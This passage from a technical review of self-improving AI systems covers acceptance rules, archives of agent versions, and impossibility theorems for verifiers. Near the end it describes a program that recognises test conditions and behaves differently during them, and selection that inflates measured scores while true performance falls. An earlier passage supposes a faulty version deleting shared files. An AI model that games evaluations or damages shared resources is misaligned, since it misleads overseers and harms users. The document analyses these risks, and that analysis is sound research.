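4. Add the network in its final form to the set, keep the version chosen in step 2 as well, and return to step 2.

Two runs from the same version can produce different networks, because the network chooses its actions partly at random. The "monotonic" in the name refers to step 2, where a higher score means more running time, not to performance rising from one run to the next.

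### Setting the shares

Suppose the set contains three versions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the system runs them in the proportions 1:2:4. Ignoring any changes they make along the way, the system earns

(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.8)/7 = 0.63

per step. The best version alone would earn 0.8, so keeping the alternatives alive costs about a fifth of the reward. Steeper proportions lower this price. At 1:10:100 the average is 0.77, but the two weaker versions together get only 10% of the time.

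The shares also have to depend on the level of performance, not on the number of versions at that level. Suppose the set has 90 poor versions with a weight of 1 each and one good version with a weight of 4. If each version is weighted separately, the good one gets 4/94 of the time, about 4%. If all the poor versions count as one level with a weight of 1, the good one gets 4/5, or 80%.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber therefore sort versions into 100 buckets that evenly divide the range from the lowest current performance to the highest. Each bucket holds the 100 most recent versions at its level, and the system selects higher buckets exponentially more often, with a base of e²⁰ (about 485 million). If that factor applies across the whole range, each bucket is about 1.2 times as likely to be selected as the one below it. When all the buckets are occupied, the top ten get more than 85% of the runs,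 and the average run starts four or five buckets below the top. If the factor instead applied to each step between buckets, the system would almost never run a version from below the top bucket.

In the extreme case, which the paper also allows, only the best version runs. FME then becomes a greedy rule with self-generated candidates.

### What happens to a harmful change

Suppose one of the three versions produces a fourth that earns no reward, and the system gives the fourth a weight of 0.5. The fourth version gets 1/15 of the computing time, and the average reward falls from 0.63 to 0.59. A system with a single history that adopted the same change would earn no reward until it undid the change.

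Even many bad versions together need not cause a large loss. If each level has twice the weight of the level below, the top level gets more than half the computing time, however many weaker levels there are. But this protects the version with the best measured reward, and that reward may just have been due to luck. FME sets no limit on the chance of a false acceptance, and the average reward can fall when a new version enters the set.

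The system is especially weak at catching harmful changes made late in a run. If a network earns 0.8 per step for 990 steps and then ruins itself, its average over the run is still 0.79, so the system stores the ruined network in a bucket near the top. The next run from that network earns nothing, and the resulting network goes into a low bucket. But the published loop never corrects the first ruined network's score, so that network could keep getting computing time until newer versions push it out of its bucket.

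The success-story algorithm, by contrast, keeps one history and restores old settings when reward stops rising. Kirsch and Schmidhuber argue that this makes exploration slower and harder to spread over many processors. Their point about processors is convincing because FME can start runs from many stored versions at once. They didn't compare the two methods in an experiment, so the difference in speed is untested.

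FME needs more memory at first because it stores whole networks, up to 10,000 of them, while the success-story algorithm saves only the parts that changed. This is no problem for a network of three small layers, but 10,000 copies of a 100-gigabyte model would fill a million gigabytes. However, FME's store has a fixed maximum size, unlike the success-story algorithm's stack of old settings.

The success-story algorithm credits a change with the reward from later changes that it made possible, whereas FME ranks each version by its own average. Under FME, a version that is a good starting point for later changes therefore gets little computing time unless it also scores well.

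Giving a version only a small share of computing time doesn't protect against permanent damage, just as letting a new policy make only a few of the decisions doesn't. In the experiments, each version ran in complete isolation, but if the versions shared one set of files, the fourth version could delete them the first time it ran.

### The experiments

Kirsch and Schmidhuber compared FME with hill climbing, which keeps the better of two networks but creates candidates by adding random noise to the weights. They tuned the amount of noise to make the comparison fair to hill climbing.

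The easiest task was a two-armed bandit, a game with two levers, one of which always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, FME found a network that always chose the rewarded lever. Hill climbing did equally well.

In the cart-pole task, where the network moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright, FME improved faster than hill climbing over five runs. It ended with a network that balanced the pole for about 100 steps, a modest result given that the usual versions of the task last 200 or 500 steps. The researchers take the faster progress as a sign that FME selects for better ways of self-modifying as well as for better behaviour. Another possible explanation is that the network's structured changes were more useful than random noise from the start. Comparing the changes made by early and late versions of the network would help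 to show which is right.

In the last task, the lever that gave a reward switched at random intervals. Networks that received their previous reward as an input learned to switch levers, while networks without that input failed. So selection produced networks that could learn from reward, although no one had programmed them to.

The paper describes its evaluation as minimalistic. The evaluation also tests self-modification more than the division of time, because the baseline changed the source of the candidates. None of the experiments compares graded shares of computing time with running only the best version, so they don't show whether the alternatives were worth the time they took.

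Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether FME is itself a small fixed optimiser, the kind of thing they wanted to eliminate. FME has no hand-written rule for changing a network's weights, but its rule for selecting between the results is as fixed as any acceptance rule. People chose the reward, the length of a run, the buckets and how steeply the share of computing time rises with performance, and the network can't alter any of these.

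### Algorithm portfolios

Computer scientists had long divided computing time between programs that don't modify themselves. In *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems*, Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997) borrowed the idea of a portfolio from finance. If nobody knows which algorithm will solve a problem fastest, a computer can run several and stop when one succeeds.

*Algorithm Selection as a Bandit Problem with Unbounded Losses* (Gagliolo and Schmidhuber, 2008) gives the running time of a portfolio of algorithms that share a processor. If algorithm *k* would need time *t*ₖ alone and gets a share *s*ₖ of the processor, the portfolio finishes after the smallest value of *t*ₖ/*s*ₖ.

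A system that gives its current version 90% of the time and a candidate 10% never takes more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as long as the current version alone. This holds for every problem, however bad the candidate is, and needs no statistical test. However, until the system raises the candidate's share, a good candidate helps only if it is at least nine times as fast as the current version. The guarantee requires that the system can recognise a correct solution and that the two programs don't interfere with each other.

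Learning how to divide computing time between programs can work better than always running the best single program. Gagliolo and Schmidhuber tested this on 1,899 logic problems, each asking whether a set of conditions can all be true together. They used one program that was quick when the answer was yes but ran forever when it was no, and another that always finished. Using only the second program took about 40% longer than an ideal choice for each problem, while their method took 22% longer than that ideal. They also prove a limit on how much longer their method is expected to take than the best of the time-allocation rules it can choose from. The limit doesn't compare the method with the best algorithm, so it guarantees little if all of those rules are poor.

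Gomes and Selman (2013), in *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, point out that mixing algorithms gains nothing if one is ahead at every time limit. They also found that the best mix depends on the number of processors. On one puzzle, the best choice for two processors was two copies of the steadier method, but for 20 processors it was 20 copies of the other method, because one of them was likely to get lucky and finish early. Ranking versions by their average, as FME does, would miss the value of a less steady version that sometimes finishes early.

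Noisy scores make it harder to set each program's share of computing time. *Algorithm Portfolios for Noisy Optimization* (Cauwet, Liu and colleagues, 2015) proves that a portfolio can come close to the best of its programs if it compares the answers they gave earlier in the run, when the differences are easier to detect. If two programs have errors of 0.1 and 0.2 after 100 steps, and 0.001 and 0.002 after 10,000, the later gap is a hundredth of the size and takes about 10,000 times as many measurements to detect. Comparing old answers works when the programs keep improving at steady rates, but a network that rewrites its own way of learning may not improve steadily.

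### Keeping alternatives or waiting longer

A mathematical model gives one reason to spend computing time on alternatives. *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution* (Lu, Towers and Foerster, 2023) describes each version by a list of numbers, the first of which is its score. In each generation, every later number is added to the one before it, with some random noise.

Take version A with the numbers 10, 1, 0 and version B with 9, 1, 1. Without noise, their scores develop like this:

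| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 19 |

A system that keeps only the best version drops B immediately. Lu and colleagues prove that in their model, such a system never favours the third number or any later one, whereas a system that keeps two or more versions does. In their simulations, adding more numbers made scores grow faster when two versions were kept, but made little difference when only one was. The model is very simple, but it suggests that running only the best version may lose the improvements that take longest to show.

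Judging A and B after three generations would also pick B, even if only one could survive. Yom (2026) takes this approach in *Greedy dynamical meta-learning*, but notes that by the time a run stands out, the network may have lost whatever made it good. In a simulated example, the best run's hidden ability peaked after about 0.25 units of time, but the runs' performances were easiest to tell apart after about 1. Yom's method therefore saves each candidate early, continues several runs from that point, and develops the next generation from the winner's saved state. This could keep FME from storing the ruined network described earlier with a good score. Yom offers only theory and toy simulations, and leaves open whether keeping several lines would work better.

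*Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*, by Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025), tests self-modification in a population. The networks make randomly changed copies of themselves and control how large the changes are, and the best third survive each generation. In cart-pole runs of 1,500 generations, the researchers reversed the controls after 600 and switched them back after 1,000. The best networks regained a perfect score after both switches in all ten runs, and none of five other methods did so consistently. Several of those methods also kept the best third, so the advantage probably came from how the networks generated changes.

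A smaller demonstration by Pedersen and colleagues is more relevant to keeping alternatives. The best network in the original environment left no lasting line of descendants, and the network that eventually won after the environment changed came from a parallel line that had split off earlier. A system that kept only one survivor per generation could easily have lost that line. The researchers also retested parents alongside their offspring every generation, so a network couldn't survive in the new environment on a high score from the old one.

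The clearest evidence for the division of computing time itself comes from Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*. They had language models improve solutions to mathematical and combinatorial problems along several parallel lines of search, while an algorithm learned how many model calls to give each line. Across eight combinations of model and task, the average score was 12.3% higher than with the strongest older allocation method, with the same models, prompts and scoring. The gains were largest where results varied most between runs. These systems improve solutions to a problem, not their own code, so the result may not carry over to self-modification.

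## What does a guarantee cost in the ability to explore?

A system that adopts only better versions of itself can't pass through a worse one, even when the worse one leads to something much better. Suppose version A solves 50% of its tasks. One edit turns A into version B, which solves 45%, and a further edit turns B into version C, which solves 70%. If no single edit improves A, A is a *local optimum*, and a system that must improve at every step will stay there. The system can still reach C if it keeps using A while it explores B separately, but this takes extra testing and more than one copy of the system.

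### The route from A to C

A strict acceptance rule rejects B, so the system never reaches C. Testing errors can help by letting B through. On 40 tasks, the greedy rule mistakenly adopts B about 29% of the time, while the betting test described earlier does so less than 2% of the time. A more reliable test therefore makes the system less likely to reach C. A tolerance for small losses would let B through, but it would also accept every other version that loses 5 points and leads to no later improvement.

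The proposer could also make both edits at once. Suppose it chooses at random from 1,000 possible edits, of which only one turns A into B and only one turns B into C. A system that keeps B and continues from it needs about 2,000 attempts on average to reach C, while one that has to guess both edits together needs about a million.

Under the success-story algorithm, B takes effect immediately, but C has to appear soon. Suppose each version's reward per step equals its score, A runs for 100 steps, and the system then adopts B and evaluates it at step 200. If C hasn't appeared by then, the algorithm restores A. If C appears after step 180 but before the evaluation, the algorithm undoes both changes, because the average reward since step 100 is no higher than 0.50.

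Fitness monotonic execution continues to run B for a share of the time. If A gets twice as much time as B, and B needs 100 steps of its own to produce C, C appears after 300 steps. If B gets only 1% of the time, C appears after 10,000 steps. Running B instead of A loses 5 units of reward in both cases, so a smaller share delays C without reducing that loss.

A Gödel machine adopts B only if it can prove that doing so raises its total future reward. If 1,000 steps remain and C is certain to appear after 100, adopting B yields 675 units of reward and staying with A yields 500. But the proof would have to cover what later edits to B will produce, and a machine that could prove that could probably write C directly.

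### Keeping every working version

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used an archive to get past local optima. They began with one coding agent, which consisted of a fixed language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each of the 80 iterations had five steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Give another language model the log of a task that the parent failed, and ask it for one general improvement.
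3. Let the parent edit its own code to make the improvement.
4. Test the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. Store the agent if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score, α, and on *n*, the number of working agents it has already produced. Each agent gets the weight

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

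and the system chooses agents in proportion to their weights. If A and B are the only versions, A has a weight of 0.25, because it has already produced B. B has a weight of 0.38, so the system chooses B 60% of the time. Once C exists, it gets 67% of the choices, A gets 19% and B gets 14%. No agent's chance falls to zero unless it solves every task.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full method with three restricted versions on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

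| Method | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edit the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The run that always edited the best agent is the most useful comparison here, because it could never build on a version like B. It ended 10 points lower on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot. The run without an archive was closer to a rule that accepts almost everything than to a strict one, because it kept the latest agent that could still edit code, even if that agent was worse.

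The history of the best SWE-bench agent contains two steps like the one from A to B. At iterations 4 and 56, an agent scored lower than its parent, but later edits to it led to an agent better than all its predecessors.

These comparisons have weaknesses. The 8-point difference on Polyglot is four tasks out of 50, and Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full method, which averaged 40.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A SWE-bench run of the full method also cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 each for the run without an archive and the run in which the original agent made every edit, so some of the difference in scores may come from the extra computation.

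The best score in an archive also tends to overstate progress, because it can't fall. Suppose every edit to A is equally likely to add or remove 5 points. The edits don't improve the score on average, but the best of ten new versions will score 55% about 999 times in 1,000.

### What self-editing contributed

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of their result to agents getting better at improving themselves. A later analysis of their runs, *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), found no sign that better agents made better edits. The change in score from an edit didn't grow with the parent's score, and the average change fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. Better agents have less room for improvement, which may hide some increase in their skill at editing.

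The same analysis found that an edit was more likely to leave a working agent when agents edited themselves than when the original agent made every edit. The rates were 49% and 33% on SWE-bench, and 75% and 23% on Polyglot. The original agent broke other agents more often as their scores rose. Self-editing may therefore have helped mainly by allowing more lines of descent to continue.

The size of this benefit varies. In another system, *SelfSearch* (2026), keeping the original editor throughout lowered the final success rate by only 1.7 points with one language model and 2.9 with another. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) points out that the benefit can also depend on the model. In one earlier system, a program that had improved itself was better at improving other programs when it used GPT-4, but not when it used GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

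In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns a failure into a suggested improvement, and the agents can't change it. *Hyperagents* describes an extension in which agents can edit this step too. Each agent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that rewrites both parts. The system chooses parents much as before, by score and number of working offspring.

The researchers ran each method five times for 100 iterations. The agents had to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers and to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on separate test tasks, with 95% confidence intervals.

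| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full method | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Original improver throughout | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

The repeated runs make this stronger evidence than the earlier table. However, the starting agent scored zero on paper decisions only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. In the runs without an archive, each new agent automatically replaced the previous one. The experiment therefore shows that keeping an archive is better than adopting every new agent, but it doesn't test an archive against a rule that keeps the best version.

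Most versions in such an archive can be poor. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) examined 40-generation runs of the same method on coding tasks. In the median run, new agents solved an average of 17% of ten preliminary tasks, and only 5% of the agents solved the four tasks needed for a full evaluation. When a model learned from past edits to predict which changes would help, the share that reached full evaluation rose to 45%.

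### Judging a version by its descendants

A system that keeps an archive of many weak versions still has to choose which ones to develop further. *Hyperagents* describes a direct way to measure an agent's ability to improve others. The system uses the agent as a fixed editor for 50 iterations and records how much better the best resulting agent is than the starting one. On a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, the original editor's median gain was zero. Editors that had developed on predicting paper acceptance and designing robot rewards produced large gains, although they had never worked on grading. But running 50 iterations for every version in an archive would take far too long.

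The Huxley-Gödel Machine of Wang and colleagues estimates this ability by pooling the existing test results of a version and all its descendants, a group biologists call a *clade*. Suppose the system has tested A, B and C on 20 tasks each, and they solved 10, 9 and 14.

| Version | Own results | Results with descendants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10/20 = 50% | 33/60 = 55% |
| B | 9/20 = 45% | 23/40 = 57.5% |
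| C | 14/20 = 70% | 14/20 = 70% |

B's own score is lower than A's, but its pooled score is higher because C counts for more of it.

Because a few tests can mislead, the system chooses which version to edit partly at random, rather than always choosing the one with the highest pooled score. For each version, it draws a number from a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*) distribution, where *s* and *f* are the combined successes and failures of the version and its descendants. This distribution is centred near the pooled score and narrows as results accumulate. The system then edits the version with the highest draw. Before C exists, A's pooled record is 19 out of 40 and B's is 9 out of 20, so B gets the next edit about 43% of the time. The draws vary less as the budget runs out, so the system concentrates on its strongest lines.

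Under a separate rule, the system may create a new version only if the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of versions. This allows about 16 versions after 100 tests and 55 after 800. Otherwise, the system tests an existing version on one more task, favouring versions whose own results are good. It can therefore drop a poor version after a few failures, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks.

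The next table breaks down the correlations mentioned earlier between each estimate and the best score among a version's descendants. Wang and colleagues left the version's own results and the branch containing its best descendant out of the pooled estimate, so that the estimate would not include the result it was meant to predict. SICA is an earlier self-improving coding agent. The first figure in each cell gives more weight to versions with more tests, and the second weights all versions equally.

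| Estimate | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA's score | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.27 / 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine's score | 0.29 / 0.41 | 0.38 / 0.36 |
| Pooled results of descendants | 0.78 / 0.51 | 0.63 / 0.87 |

Pooling gave higher correlations in every column, but on SWE-bench its advantage was small when all versions counted equally. Each method also built its own archive, so the estimates were tested on the descendants of different versions.

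After 800 tests, the best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% for SICA, which stopped working properly partway through. On Polyglot, the results were 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is only two tasks out of 60. The saving in computation is more convincing, since the Polyglot run took 347 processor-hours, compared with 2,385 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

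In a larger run by Wang and colleagues, which used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. It also rose from 34.8% to 40.1% on 207 tasks from a related set that the search had not used, so at least part of the gain carried over.

They also prove that a system which knew the true value of each version's line of descent could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent counts, tests are repeatable and proofs take no time. The theorem doesn't establish how close the estimate comes to the true value.

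### Does a version's own score mislead?

Later results suggest that the answer depends on the tasks. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) reports that selecting by current score picked the version with the most potential for improvement more than 55% of the time on coding tasks, compared with 25% for a random choice. On general tasks, it did worse than a random choice. The case for looking beyond a version's own score, which Wang and colleagues first made for coding, therefore seems stronger outside that field.

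*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) compared the two ways of choosing parents in twelve runs for each of two language models and two benchmarks. In all four settings, pooling the results of descendants produced a final agent that scored higher on separate tasks, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. But this wasn't a clean test of the choice of parents, because the runs that pooled results also created 144 or 176 new versions, while the others created 24. The others created fewer because they used most of their tests to fit a formula for predicting scores.

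Pooling has another weakness, which Darzi and colleagues state as a theorem. It gives every new version the same estimate, whatever the edit does, until someone tests that version or one of its descendants. In the example, B gets credit for C only after C exists. Their method instead predicts an edit's value from its text and the parent version's score. It had the highest average in all four settings, but its lead over pooling was 0.1 to 2.7 points and could be due to chance in the one setting where they report a confidence interval.

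A weak version can also help without becoming a parent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents but gave the editor more to compare. If B solves a task that A fails, the system can give A the record of B's attempt and prompt it to adapt what worked. With this and a similar comparison across tasks, one agent's score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. A system that deletes B loses this information as well as the route to C.

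More exploration doesn't always help. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) starts with a simple search that always builds on the best program so far, then adds larger archives and random choices from the whole history. The random choices helped on some tasks and destabilised the search on others. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple methods matched elaborate evolutionary ones. These searches improve solutions to problems rather than the agent itself, but they involve the same choice between building on the best version and building on weaker ones.

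### Keeping the version in use apart

A system can keep using A while it studies B in isolation. When it finds C, the acceptance rule compares C with A, and C replaces A. The true score of the version in use goes from 0.50 to 0.70 without ever falling, even though the search passed through B, which scores 0.45.

Günter Rudolph, a German computer scientist, proved a general result of this kind in 1994 for genetic algorithms. These algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, written as strings of bits, and repeatedly select, combine and randomly change them. The standard algorithm finds the best possible solution sooner or later but doesn't hold on to it. If the algorithm also stores the best solution found so far, the stored solution becomes the best possible one with a probability that approaches 1. The argument has three steps:

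1. Suppose random changes flip each bit with a probability *p* between 0 and 1. Any string of *L* bits can then turn into any other in one generation, with a probability of at least *q* = *m*^*L*, where *m* is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. The chance of not having found the best string after *n* generations is therefore at most (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which approaches zero.
2. The same random changes can remove the best string from the population in any generation, so the population keeps losing it.
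3. The stored copy changes only when a better string appears. Its score therefore never falls, and once it holds the best string, it keeps it.

The result gives almost no information about speed. For 20 bits and *p* = 0.05, *q* is about 10⁻²⁶, so the argument guarantees success only after an enormous number of generations. There are only about a million strings of 20 bits, so checking each one would be far quicker. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a similar property, since almost every stored agent can still become a parent. But nobody knows whether its language model would ever produce all the edits required to reach a better agent.

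Rudolph's argument also assumes exact scores. When scores are noisy, the stored version may be the luckiest rather than the best. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), an agent for legal work revised its own procedures, and the scores of successive candidates swung by several points. The best audited score so far rose from 45.3% to 55.8%, but such a record can't fall, so its rise doesn't show that the true score never fell. Zhang and colleagues' best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

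The system therefore needs to test C against A on fresh tasks before switching. If it does, the error limits described earlier apply however many poor versions the archive contains, because only versions proposed for use count as attempts. Exploration can even reduce the amount of testing needed, because a large gain like C's takes far fewer results to detect than a small one, and a system that waits for C avoids running several tests of small improvements.

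### When exploration can't stay separate

A system can earn less overall even if the version in use never gets worse. Suppose the system takes 10% of A's running time to study other versions, and it needs 300 steps of study to find C. The search then lasts 3,000 steps, and the system loses 150 units of reward. C earns 0.2 more per step than A, so the system needs another 750 steps to make up the loss. If it stops running before then, or if no version like C exists, it would have earned more by leaving A alone.

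Wang and colleagues avoid this trade-off in their theory by assuming that only the final agent's performance counts. That is reasonable for a company that develops an agent before releasing it, although the computation still costs money. The success-story algorithm and the Gödel machine address systems that have to earn reward while they learn, and the assumption doesn't fit those.

The separation also depends on isolating the study. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in restricted environments with time limits, so that a faulty version couldn't damage the host computer.

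Some systems can't test a new version without putting it into use. A robot with one body, for example, has to run B to try it. Old records can sometimes help predict how B would perform, as in the method of Thomas and colleagues, but records collected by A may be of little use for predicting the performance of C, which is two edits away. A simulator can help only as far as it matches the real environment.

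Such a system has to accept a temporary loss or give up the chance of finding C. Suppose it can always return to A, and it tries each version like B for 100 steps, losing 5 units each time. If one in 50 of these versions leads to something like C, the search takes 5,000 steps and loses 250 units on average, and the system then needs 1,250 more steps to recover the loss. If only one in 1,000 does, the search takes an average of 100,000 steps. The system can't know which is true before it starts, and an acceptance rule that never allows a loss would prevent it from finding out.

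## What can no acceptance rule guarantee?

The acceptance rules described so far miss some improvements or let some bad changes through. More data and faster computers reduce both kinds of error, but Moser and colleagues prove that no program can accept every true improvement and reject everything else for all possible candidates. Their proof does not apply when running time is limited, but the rule can then judge only what a candidate does within the limit. Further problems arise when a system can keep enlarging what it is able to learn, or can change the evaluator that produces the scores.

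### A candidate that defeats the rule

Moser and colleagues use a simple true score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and prints 1, and 0 if it prints anything else or runs forever. The acceptance rule is a program *V* that reads the code of the current version and the candidate version, always finishes, and either accepts the candidate or rejects it.

Suppose the current version, *p*, prints 0, so its score is 0. The candidate *q* does the following:

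1. Run *V* on *p* and *q*.
2. If *V* accepts *q*, print 0.
3. If *V* rejects *q*, print 1.

If *V* accepts *q*, then *q* prints 0 and is no better than *p*, so this is a false acceptance. If *V* rejects *q*, then *q* prints 1, so *V* has missed an improvement.

*q* needs its own code for the first step. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists. The Gödel machine's program can likewise contain a full description of itself.

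*V* can't run *q* to see what it prints, because *q* starts by running *V*, and neither program would finish. Since *V* always finishes, it must decide without *q*'s output. Adding an exception for *q* doesn't help, because that creates a new rule, and the same construction gives a candidate on which the new rule fails.

The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, provided some program scores higher than another. Such scores include expected reward and benchmark success rates. The argument also covers a group of programs that review candidates together, since one program can simulate them all.

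Self-reference makes the proof short, but the difficulty exists without it. Suppose a candidate searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and prints 1 if it finds one. To judge this candidate correctly, the rule would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

Moser and colleagues say that, for judging single candidates, their theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Once *p* is fixed, "scores higher than *p*" is such a property. Moser and colleagues claim no new mathematical technique, but they add the explicit candidate that turns the rule against itself, a version of the theorem for searching, and a set of conditions that restore the guarantee.

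### Searching, chance and secrecy

A system could make progress without judging every candidate correctly, as long as it found one that was good. Let *S* be a program that reads the code of the current version and of the proposer, always finishes, and returns either one of the proposals or "none". Any proposal it returns should be a true improvement, and it should return "none" only if the proposer offers no true improvement.

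This is impossible too. Take a proposer that offers *q* first and then only copies of *p*. This time, *q* runs *S* on the proposer and prints 0 if *S* returns *q*, and 1 otherwise. If *S* returns *q*, *q* is no improvement. If it doesn't, *q* is an improvement, but *S* has returned either "none" or a copy of *p*.

Random choices don't help either. Suppose a rule tosses coins and is wrong about any given candidate at most a third of the time. Because the rule always finishes, only finitely many sequences of tosses are possible for each candidate. An ordinary program could check them all, calculate the probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least a half. That program would never be wrong, so neither it nor the coin-tossing rule can exist. The statistical tests described earlier don't conflict with this, because they limit false acceptances but don't guarantee that every improvement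 is detected.

Keeping the rule's code secret makes *q* harder to build, but *q* still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict the rule's decisions from its past ones. The theorems don't cover a rule that consults a person, because a person isn't a program that always finishes, so they don't establish whether the person would decide correctly.

A rule can avoid false acceptances altogether by requiring a proof with each candidate, as the Gödel machine does. But Moser and colleagues show that any such rule misses infinitely many improvements:

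1. By going through all possible proofs, a computer can list every pair of programs that the rule would accept.
2. No computer can list exactly the true improvements. To include *q* as an improvement on *p*, it would have to establish that *p* never prints 1, and no method can do this for every *p* that runs forever.
3. If the rule missed only finitely many improvements, someone could add them to the list in step 1 by hand. This would give the complete list that step 2 rules out.

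### What a time limit restores

The guarantee holds again if designers limit how long each version may run, how many proposals the system considers and how long it spends generating each one. A program now scores 1 only if it prints 1 within the time limit. The search runs the current version and each proposal up to that limit, and returns the first proposal that scores higher. It always finishes, and it always finds an improvement by this limited score if the proposals include one.

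The self-referring candidate no longer works, because it runs out of time and scores 0. Suppose instead that it printed its answer after *t* steps, within the limit. It would first have had to complete the whole search, which includes running the candidate itself for *t* steps as well as other work. That would take more than *t* steps, a contradiction.

The limits can grow with the size of the programs, as long as the search can calculate them before it starts. For agents that interact with an environment, Moser and colleagues also require a fixed number of interactions, finitely many actions and observations, and probabilities and rewards that are exact fractions. With arbitrary real numbers, a program can't always determine whether two scores are equal.

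### A rising measured score and a falling true score

The restored guarantee applies only to the limited score. The earlier ten-task benchmark, in which five updates raised the measured score and lowered the true one, is an example of a general construction. For a benchmark with an even number of tasks, version *i* solves the first *i* tasks immediately, fails the last *i*, and solves the rest only after the time limit.

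| Version | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late | Failed | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update turns two slow successes into one fast success and one failure, without any self-reference. A time limit at least bounds the loss. Any task solved in time is also solved, so the true score can't fall below the measured one, and in this example it must stop falling at 5. A benchmark that omits a whole kind of task provides no such bound, so its score can rise to 100% while performance on the omitted tasks drops to zero.

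Moser and colleagues recommend occasional reruns with a longer time limit, but leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapts to the rerun schedule.

### Worst cases and ordinary proposers

The impossibility theorems show that every rule fails on some candidate, but not how often. A language model that suggests clearer instructions for a coding agent is unlikely to write a program that runs the acceptance rule on itself and does the opposite. Moser and colleagues accept that useful rules may exist for restricted settings. Real systems already limit running time and the number of candidates, and the theorems don't prevent them from comparing scores correctly within those limits.

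A milder version of the self-referring candidate is more plausible. A program that can recognise a test, for example from the file names, can behave differently during it without running the acceptance rule. Such a program can pass a test with a time limit and still fail in use. It can arise without anyone designing it, because repeated selection favours whatever passes, as the experiments with reused test data showed. The construction with the falling true score therefore seems more relevant to practice than the theorems about unlimited programs. It requires only that the tests differ from the tasks that matter, which is true of nearly every benchmark.

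### When a system outgrows its data

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove a limit that comes from a shortage of data. They consider a system that learns to sort examples into two classes by picking, from a set of possible predictors, the one with the fewest errors on its training examples. Self-modification can enlarge this set, and then a low training error may no longer mean a low error on new examples.

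In their example, each predictor calculates a polynomial of a number *x* and answers yes if the result is positive. The system may raise the highest permitted degree by one whenever this appears useful. Raising it never worsens the best fit to the training data, because the old polynomials remain available. But a polynomial of degree 19 can match any yes-or-no labels on 20 different points. If the labels came from coin tosses, it would make no training errors and still be wrong half the time on new points.

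The usual measure of a set's capacity is its *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, the largest number of points that the predictors in the set can label in every possible way. For polynomials up to degree *d*, it is *d* + 1.

A set of predictors is *learnable* in this theory if some number of training examples is always enough to find a predictor close to the best one in the set. This number may depend on the accuracy and confidence required, but not on where the examples come from. The theorem of Wang, Dorchen and Jin is that the set of all predictors a system can reach by modifying itself is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The proof has two parts:

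- Suppose the dimension is *K*. With *n* examples, the training error of every predictor in the set is very likely to be within roughly √(*K*/*n*) of its true error. Once *n* is much larger than *K*, the predictor with the lowest training error is therefore close to the best.
- Suppose the dimension is infinite. For any *n*, the set can label some group of 2*n* points in every possible way. Let coin tosses fix the labels of these points, and draw *n* training examples from them at random. At least *n* points remain unseen, and the system can only guess their labels. On average it is wrong on at least a quarter of all the points, although the set contains a predictor that makes no errors.

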